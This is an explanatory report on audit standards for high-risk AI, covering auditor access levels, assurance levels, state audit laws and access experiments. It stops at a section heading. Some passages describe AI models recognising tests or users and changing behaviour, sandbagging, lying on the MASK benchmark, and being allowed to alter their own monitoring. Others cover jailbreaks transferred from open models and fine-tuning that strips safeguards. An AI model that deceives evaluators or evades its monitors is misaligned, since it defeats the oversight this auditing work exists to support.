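# Audit standards for high-risk AI systems: how much access auditors need and how much is politically feasible

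## What an AI audit is and which systems count as high-risk

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains in this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI gets less of this scrutiny, and until recently few laws required more. In July 2026 Illinois adopted a requirement for annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI. In September California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), one creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government approves or licenses to assess AI developers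 or systems. The other sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

Every law that requires AI audits has to specify what the auditor may see or leave that decision to someone else. The auditor might only be allowed to query the system and read its answers, or might also be allowed to examine the model itself, read the developer's internal records and interview its engineers. Deeper access can reveal more, but it also costs more and worries companies with secrets to protect, so an access rule has to be able to pass a legislature as well as work in practice.

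### Audits, evaluations, red teams and inspections

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people who work on AI policy use "audit" interchangeably with "evaluation", "red-teaming", "impact assessment" and "assurance", and therefore expect different things from the same exercise.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example how many questions about virology laboratory work it answers correctly. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an evaluation as a test run during an audit, and the audit as the formal process around it. A score becomes an audit finding only when somebody has stated which score is acceptable. The score itself can also mislead. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably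 measure what the assessor wants to know.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to provoke bad behaviour. Its main aim, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), is to map a model's "harm surface", meaning all the ways it could do damage. This kind of search has no pass mark. Bogen adds that some red teams look for unforeseen harms, which requires a broad mix of testers with few constraints, while others try to break a particular safeguard, which requires specialists.

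Certification is a decision, usually based on an audit, that a product or organisation meets a recognised standard. AI has few such standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found that fewer than 5% of the studies it covered refer to an established standard or certification, and that over half never specify the auditor's role. In American aviation, outside auditors must complete training in a named quality-management standard. By the review's definition, an audit requires an independent auditor, adherence to a standard, and a look at the system as a whole. Much of what researchers call AI auditing does not meet that definition.

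Unlike an auditor, a government inspector is an official who can usually compel cooperation and initiate penalties. An auditor is normally a private body that gets access through a contract or a statute requiring the developer to provide it, and it can only report what it finds. A third-party auditor is outside the developer and has no stake in the result, although the developer may still pay its fee.

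All these terms can cover both generating facts and analysing evidence, two jobs that Buck separates in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The nonprofit METR generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and analyses evidence when it reviews a risk report that the developer Anthropic has written about its own models. Buck thinks the two jobs need different skills and finds it odd that people so often lump them together. He cites *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage and colleagues include both in their definition of a frontier AI audit. Their definition also requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a check that relies only on the public product would not count. Leaving access out of the definition has one practical advantage, which is that it makes it possible to ask how much an audit with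 little access is worth.

### Four parties and what they want

A developer wants an outsider to confirm its conclusions or find flaws in them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, says an assessor can check whether the developer's own tests support its claims, or challenge the same claims with different methods. Brundage and colleagues also list commercial reasons, such as winning over cautious customers, standing out in government procurement and having evidence of reasonable care to show a court. But the developer also wants the audit to be short and cheap, and wants nothing to leak.

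Auditors want enough access to stand behind their conclusions and enough freedom to choose how to reach them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Auditors also want to be hired again, which discourages them from pressing for that access and freedom.

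Someone has to decide who qualifies as an auditor. California's registry law sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. This body would need to be able to compare auditors' work.

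The regulator wants evidence it can act on. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the claims and learn enough to write better rules later. A regulator may also want evidence for a lawsuit. Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the state's attorney general could have demanded audit reports and sued over violations.

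These wishes conflict mostly over three matters that a law has to settle: the criteria the auditor applies, the access the auditor gets and who sees the result. Settling one well does not make up for settling another badly. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act gives the auditors of very large online platforms unrestricted access to all the data they need. But Bogen doubts that these audits will prompt the right fixes, because the Act sets no concrete expectations for how a platform should handle a specific risk.

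Criteria can also be too vague to check. Many AI companies have published a safety framework, a document setting out how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a reviewer can either assess compliance with the text as written or first break it down into separate controls and check whether each is in place. The second approach is slower, but it gives the reviewer specific questions to answer in place of a general promise.

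Homewood and colleagues describe a range of options for disclosing audit results, from no disclosure, through a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed public report with follow-up actions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. When an auditor writes that private evidence looks fine, readers of a redacted report have to take the auditor's word for it.

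### Passing on compliance, failing on adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law, or its own published framework, requires. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, whatever its framework requires. A developer can pass the first and fail the second, as the case of xAI, which makes the Grok models, shows.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set one numerical release condition for loss of control, the risk that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark had to be below 0.50. MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, asks separately what it believes, and compares the answers. An answer counts as a lie if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. Three months later, xAI's *Grok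 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before responding and 0.46 for the version that responds directly. Both rates are below 0.50, so a compliance auditor applying that rule would have passed the model.

An adequacy assessor would have struggled to. The model lied on almost half the questions, more often than its predecessor, Grok 4, which lied on 43%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the margin by which the reasoning version met the threshold. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended. If so, even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of safety. xAI did say that it planned to add further thresholds, and it acknowledged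 that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Companies can dispute how even a clear numeric threshold applies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI released a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9% a week after publishing its August framework, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. xAI kept the 1-in-2 threshold in its December revision. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June mentions benchmarks and simulated deployments in its passage on loss of control but gives no figure there, so a compliance auditor has less to check in that passage than before.

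Gallagher concludes that auditing cannot make up for standards that lack substance, and that companies should not write the standards for their own audits. Gallagher also quotes an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology moves too fast for lawmakers to specify the best methods in advance. A second auditor can repeat a compliance finding, but the finding is only as meaningful as the rule itself. An assessor who judges adequacy can conclude that a rule is bad, but has to rely on a standard from elsewhere, which the developer can dispute.

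### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Lawmakers call AI systems high-risk for two different reasons. One is the system's purpose. The EU AI Act imposes special duties on systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and Colorado's legislature took a similar approach in its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. Medical decisions are another common case. Under such laws, even a crude scoring formula becomes high-risk once a bank uses it to decide loans.

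Other laws are based on what a model could do in anyone's hands, or on its own. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk. Its definition, which xAI (2025) reproduced in its December framework, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

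A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model, and several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier models by performance, including any system no more than a year behind the state of the art, because capability is more directly related to risk. An advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model.

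The two meanings of "high-risk" require different evidence. Auditors can often count use-based harms, because these tend to be frequent and to fall on identifiable people. The catastrophes in SB 53 are rare or have never happened, so auditors have to reason from capabilities and safeguards instead. A single product can be high-risk in both senses, as when a vendor builds a hiring tool on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

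The first example is a CV-screening tool that a software company sells to employers. It scores each application, and recruiters read only the high scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool passes 60 of the men and 54 of the women. The women's pass rate divided by the men's, known as the adverse impact ratio, is 27% over 30%, or 0.9, which is above the 0.8 that US agencies have traditionally used as a warning line. But 40 of the women have had a long career break, and the tool passed only 2 of them. An auditor who can send in test CVs will find this only if they think to vary the career break. The vendor may also have trained the tool to predict whom managers hired in the past rather than who did the job well. The auditor couldn't tell this from the scores, however many test CVs they sent, and would need to see the training data or the design documents.

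The other case is a frontier model that its developer uses only in-house, to write code and run experiments, including some on the model's own successors. Outsiders cannot query it, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment. Even if an auditor can query the model and finds no fault in its answers, it may have detected that it was being tested. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they identify as the user, as Krywko recounts. The effects were small on average. But older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, and newer models' reasoning no longer does. Other faults lie outside the model. Engineers may have given it permission to change the software that monitors it, or managers may have overruled the safety team to meet a deadline.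 An auditor would learn of these from access logs, internal messages and interviews.

### Political feasibility

The political feasibility of an access rule depends on whether a legislature can enact it and whether anyone can carry it out once it is law, and these two questions often have different answers.

SB 1047 would have required third-party compliance audits, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, passed, as did New York's RAISE Act. According to Gallagher, both passed by building on companies' existing safety frameworks, because no bill could have passed without working with the industry's approach.

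Obstacles remain even after a law on AI audits passes. New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools made audits mandatory, but in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology judges that its scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Singer and colleagues list decisions that California still faces under SB 53, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people with those skills are scarce. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and consider the top two technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

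## Kinds of auditor access and levels of assurance

Software testers call a test "black-box" when they see only a program's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" when they can also read its code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to AI audits and added a new one, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built a system and runs it. Brundage and colleagues use the same vocabulary in their assurance levels.

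### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions, try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, or run a program that searches for inputs that cause failures. With the CV-screening tool, the auditor can send the same CV twice, once with a long career break and once without, and compare the scores. A few hundred such pairs can show with confidence whether the tool marks applicants down for career breaks. In the earlier example, that penalty accounts for the whole gap between the sexes. Of the 160 women without a long break, 52 (32.5%) passed, slightly more than the men's 30%.

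Showing that a fault is absent is much harder. If an auditor sends n randomly chosen requests and none produces a harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 requests without a harmful answer, that limit is 1 in 1,000, so a model that answers 100 million requests a day could still give up to 100,000 harmful answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble real ones, but people who want to misuse a model don't choose their requests at random. Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

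They list other weaknesses. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. If a separate filter screens the model's answers, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused a request or the filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match the reasoning that produced the answer.

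*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any informative audit needs. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, work regardless of its internals, and carry less risk than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because Casper and colleagues want to supplement queries, not replace them. But the 2024 paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for frontier models that can recognise a test or respond differently to different users.

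### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access gives the auditor some of the system's internal information, though how much varies. For the CV tool, it might mean the sub-scores for education, experience and employment gaps that the tool adds up to get a final score. For the frontier model, it might mean the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor who sees those probabilities can tell when a change of wording makes a harmful answer slightly more likely, even if the model still refuses, and can keep adjusting the wording in that direction. The auditor's conclusions are still mostly about behaviour, but reaching them takes fewer queries.

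White-box access gives an auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how a small change in one number would affect the result). The auditor can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

Gradients make attacks much more efficient because the auditor can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. Many attacks on closed models are first developed using white-box access to another model. For example, researchers got past the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with prompts they had worked out on a freely downloadable model. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a tester who writes prompts by hand would be unlikely to find them.

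Fine-tuning shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor of the in-house frontier model could use the same method to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights. A model that refuses every question about weapons may still contain the information needed to answer, and a black-box auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether it does.

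White-box access also lets auditors look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than a large set of even-handed sample chats. The same method could show whether the CV tool represents an applicant's sex. But the classifier might fail only because it is too weak, or succeed only because it inferred sex from the career break. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet work out in detail how a state-of-the-art model computes its answers.

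They also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any of these procedures on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, copying is the only ability the auditor loses relative to full white-box access.

### Outside-the-box access

An auditor with all of a frontier model's weights still can't see whether engineers gave the model permission to change its own monitoring software. Finding that out requires outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documents, deployment details and internal test results. This is a different kind of access from white-box access, not a higher level of it, though simple rankings tend to put it at the top. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an auditor with only the weights can't check the training data or development methods, and an auditor with only documents can't test the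 model.

For the CV tool, documents may be more useful to an auditor than weights, because they show what the vendor trained the tool to predict and perhaps whether anyone objected to that choice. For the frontier model, an auditor with internal test results would know which dangers the developer has already looked for and could look for others.

Outside-the-box information ranges from a model card, the short public summary that developers publish with a model, to a complete set of training records. A law that grants access to "documentation" could mean either. The developer wrote most of this material, so an auditor who relies on it has to consider whether it is complete and true.

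Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone, and that interpreting an audit's result requires knowing what access the auditor had. They add that a weak audit can be worse than none, since it may lead people to trust a system without good reason, and that early practices tend to become rules. When Google lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their own case rests mainly on what researchers have done with open models. Several later experiments address the separate question of whether deeper access helps real audit teams find more.

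### What a ranking of access leaves out

Two auditors with the same kind of access to a system can produce very different audits, partly because they may differ in their access to the people who built it. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. It covers access to systems, data and documentation, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who made the system. Yet an interview may be the only way to learn that a documented approval step is a formality. Brundage and colleagues list several kinds of contact with staff, including formal interviews with board members, casual conversations, attendance at meetings and walkthroughs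 in which the auditor follows one task from start to finish.

A newer problem with interviews is that the engineer may not know the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to the way a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Someone on the team would have to understand the design and how the code behaves, but nobody would have to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour, which no one in the field can do. If the team failed, work on that piece and any release that depends on it would stop until the team fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier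 AI with such a rule. Auditors could also use the idea more modestly, to judge how much weight to give a developer's explanation of its own system, which is weak evidence if the person giving it has never read the code.

Time, query limits and computing power limit how much an auditor can test. An auditor limited by the developer to 1,000 requests a day can send 21,000 in three weeks. If none goes wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 7,000 on the failure rate. When each test is a long task that takes an AI agent several hours, the auditor may manage only a few hundred, and the upper limit is then nearer 1 in 100. Fine-tuning also needs computing power and well-chosen settings, which developers often spend weeks or months finding. An auditor who starts without those settings may fail to bring out an ability and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. After an early audit by METR,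 Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. But a developer that knows the auditor's approach could also steer the result.

Assurance also depends on which model the auditor sees. A developer usually has older and newer versions, variants for particular customers, research models used only internally, and "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse. Brundage and colleagues warn against abstraction errors, in which an auditor's conclusions are right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor may check the safer public product while the company runs a riskier model internally. After the audit, the developer may enable a new tool or loosen a filter, which can make the same weights behave differently. Parts that each pass an audit can still be dangerous together,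 and a company with a well-protected public product may store its weights carelessly.

Audits also differ in who may publish the findings. Under the Illinois law, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The full report goes to a state agency and the attorney general. The public therefore gets the auditor's findings from the company being audited. An auditor with less access but the freedom to publish might tell outsiders more.

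### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long distinguished between limited assurance and reasonable assurance, which deserves more confidence. For limited assurance, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit, then reports in a negative form, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests records and controls directly and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly stated. Reasonable assurance is high but never absolute. In everyday accounting language, a limited assurance engagement is a review, and only a reasonable assurance engagement is an audit.

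The difference is easy to miss in a report on AI. "We found no evidence that the model can help with cyberattacks" expresses limited assurance, and it can be true whether the auditor looked hard or hardly looked at all.

In accounting, an accountant who can't get the records needed for an opinion has a scope limitation, and must either qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Buck points out that if an assessor gives its best guess instead of a penalty, a developer with unusually bad practices does better by hiding them. But if the assessor marks down every refusal, the developer can say that the assessor has no idea what is going on inside. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies, rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed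 little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Reporting the refusal as a scope limitation, separately from any score, would avoid part of the problem because readers could tell which conclusions were based on evidence rather than on its absence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extend the accounting distinction between limited and reasonable assurance into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is their version of limited assurance, and AAL-2, which they label "moderate", corresponds to reasonable assurance. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go beyond anything accountants normally offer. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates.

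| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its written reasoning and output probabilities; control over some safety filters; selected documents and interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; the ability to remove all safeguards; samples of logs and training data; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
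| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; authority to examine anything; continuous access to relevant safety communications | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

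An AAL-1 auditor examines one system and largely relies on the company's statements about the rest. In three weeks with the frontier model, the auditor could find that it writes working code for cyberattacks, if standard tests reveal this. The auditor would probably not find an ability that takes skill to draw out, and would miss any deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues admit that under some standards in other fields, an engagement like this wouldn't count as an audit. They include it because it still gives more evidence than a company's own assessment.

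At AAL-2 the auditor examines how the company works as well as particular systems, and bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads release checklists and complaint records, and uses a statistical signature to confirm that the audited model is the one customers get. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could. These checks can expose carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and differences between written policy and daily practice. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't lying. If managers had overruled the safety team about the frontier model, an AAL-2 auditor would find out only if that decision was in the sample or someone mentioned it in an interview.

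AAL-3 puts all the company's activities within the audit's scope by default. The auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen, and totals the company's computing use to check for large undeclared runs. This should catch most concealment, but it depends on monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues therefore think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are extremely high.

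At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Accounting has no such standard. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, with a possible US-Chinese agreement on AI safety in mind. Even at this level, an entirely new method of evasion might succeed.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't say who should have to meet the top two levels, and they doubt that being more prescriptive would be realistic yet.

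AAL-4 isn't achievable yet because the auditor would have to prove that nothing is missing. Ruling out a secret model means accounting for every chip and what it did, which is harder than inspecting a known model. AAL-4 relies on hardware attestation (signed evidence from a chip of its identity and what it is running), logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Much of this doesn't exist at the necessary scale. By January 2026, one test of protected hardware by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought then that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, but only if somebody invested in all three soon.

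Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as black-box, but it includes the model's written reasoning and output probabilities, which they classify as grey-box in their glossary. If legislators copied this label into a statute that required only "black-box access", a developer could reasonably withhold both.

### Deep access with low assurance, and the reverse

An audit can combine deep access with low assurance, in ways that more access of the same kind wouldn't fix. Suppose the developer gives an auditor the weights of a two-month-old version of its frontier model for two days. The access is white-box, but the auditor has no time to fine-tune the model and can't tell whether the version now in use is the same. Or suppose the auditor has months and reads every log, but the developer could have edited the logs beforehand.

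Shallow access can support high assurance if the claim is narrow enough. One working jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, proves that the safeguards can fail, and anyone can repeat it. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. An auditor who collects a year of applications and results directly from employers can state the CV tool's adverse impact ratio for that year with near certainty, without looking inside the tool. But the auditor could say very little about what caused that ratio or what it will be next year.

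The degree of assurance therefore applies to a particular claim, and one label for a whole audit can mislead. AALs also combine access, time, scope and independence into a single number, which won't always fit real audits. For example, an auditor with white-box access for three weeks has the access of AAL-3 but the duration of AAL-1. Buck counts the scale among those that make companies easy to compare, which helps anyone who wants to press them to improve. He also thinks easy comparison makes developers less willing to share private information, because sharing it then does them more harm.

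Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. They designed the method for AI agents (systems that use tools and act with little supervision) and for audits in which the auditor also uses AI. They think a tool that scores job applications but leaves the decision to a human needs only a conventional audit.

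Their scale for principal independence measures who controls the auditor. A review by the system's own operators scores 0, and one by another team in the same company scores 1. A review by an outside firm paid by the company scores 2, and one by an auditor whom a regulator or other third party appoints and pays scores 3. The evidence scale measures who could have altered the records without detection. The system's own account of its actions scores 0, ordinary logs that the provider controls score 1, and signed records with outside witnesses score 2. The top grade requires protected hardware that would also expose records fabricated from the start.

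A system's "substrate" is the set of technical parts it depends on, such as the underlying model, its tools and its filters. If the auditor's AI and the audited AI share these parts, they are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a given fault 1% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the 10% miss rate. With perfect correlation this rises to 10%, and the second system adds nothing. Similarly, n auditors of the same sort are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

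The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a weakness in any one of them is enough for a company to get a pass it doesn't deserve. Even a regulator's own auditor therefore gets 0 if they run the company's model on the company's own account of events, and white-box access to records that the company could have rewritten gets no more than 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander extend Casper and colleagues' argument by pointing out that an auditor may see everything and still be unable to tell whether it's genuine.

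Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how such audits might perform on an AI agent that checks invoices. In their model, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent catches and reports only 8.9% of the hardest type of fault, even with tamper-evident records. An in-house team with a different model and the best records catches and reports 51.6%. These figures come from values they chose, not from real audits, and some of those values matter a lot. Under another reasonable reading of the top substrate grade, the in-house team's figure falls to 30.6%. The comparison does show that an outside auditor may lack an important kind of independence if it uses the same model family as the agent.

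Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three scores because the overall grade can hide large differences between audits. In their model, audits with a grade of 1 catch anywhere from none to 51.6% of the hardest faults. The scores also don't measure completeness. A record that is impossible to forge may still describe only half of what happened, so Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to state separately what each important record leaves out.

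AALs and the three scores are more useful together than separately. Brundage and colleagues' levels reflect how broadly and for how long the auditor looked, which the three scores leave out. But the levels combine resistance to deception with everything else in a single ranking, so a reader can't tell from the level whether a long and thorough audit relied on editable logs. A regulator could ask for both on one page at the front of the report, with the auditor's access, time, evidence and scope limitations listed separately for each main conclusion. This would cost much less than raising every audit by a level.

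### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Illinois's law adopts none of these schemes and instead requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are written rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting, but frontier AI has no comparable rules.

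Some partial standards exist. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, for having the right management processes, and Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development. Bodkin and colleagues observe that such a certificate doesn't show that staff understand what they are building. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies who may issue these certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it covers impartiality but not shared technology or whether evidence is genuine. AEF-1, which covers the conditions for an evaluation, is voluntary, and AALs are still a proposal.

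Before the bill passed, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then added provisions on who may audit, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The law now requires technical expertise in frontier AI safety. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

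A requirement like this lets whoever writes the standards determine the content of the rule. They have some time to do so, since Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to hire an auditor starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* argues that for the requirement to serve its purpose, auditors need to strengthen their methods and terms of engagement, and developers need to replace vague promises in their safety frameworks with ones an auditor can check.

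Until somebody does this work, auditors could interpret the phrase using the general principles of accounting, such as gathering enough evidence for each conclusion and disclosing every scope limitation. An auditor who had accepted the developer's word would then have trouble claiming to have met the standard. Alternatively, "generally accepted" could come to mean whatever the first few auditors and developers agree on. Casper and colleagues describe other fields in which the companies that a law is meant to control end up shaping what compliance means. With few auditors, and developers choosing among them, one or two early contracts could set the practice for everyone.

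Even the subject of the audit is open to interpretation. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the law, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring describes audits that examine "model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to a judgement of adequacy. The two would require different access. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own procedures mainly needs records and interviews, and might never need access to the weights. Judging the model's risks requires at least extensive queries and, for some conclusions, the ability to fine-tune the model.

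The level of assurance is just as uncertain. An accountant would take "audit" to mean reasonable assurance. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, that is AAL-2, which takes several months, involves interviews across the company and costs $1 million or more. But a developer could point out that the scheme also calls AAL-1 an audit, and that AAL-1 takes a few weeks and costs perhaps a third as much.

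## What experiments show about the value of deeper access

To measure how much deeper access improves an audit, researchers have to run the same audit with different amounts of access, on systems whose faults they already know, and count how often the auditor is right. Casper and colleagues' case for deep access doesn't include this measurement.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran the most systematic comparison of this kind in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They argue that the dispute over access overlooks auditors' need for data and computing power. "Data" here means queries to the model, not its training data. If extra queries can make up for missing access, an auditor who can't inspect the model's internals could ask for more queries instead.

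### Trading access for queries and computing power

The researcher chooses a question for the auditor, such as how differently a model treats two groups, and a way to score the answer, such as the average size of the error. A small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. It takes whatever the auditor could obtain from the model and estimates the answer. The researcher trains the probe on examples with known answers and scores it on new ones.

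The researcher then varies what information the probe receives. At the lowest level of access, it receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds the numerical score or probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. The researcher also varies the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing power. For each combination, the researcher tries different probe designs and keeps the best score.

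Finally, the researcher draws lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line passes through both "100 queries, final answers only" and "10 queries, one hidden layer", access to the hidden layer substitutes for 90 queries in that case. If the lines run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't change the score.

Another method might do better with the same resources, so each score is a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. The highest level of access in these experiments is also much more limited than what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. The probes read activations but never fine-tune the model, and the experiments don't test access to training data, documents or interviews.

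### Fairness gaps

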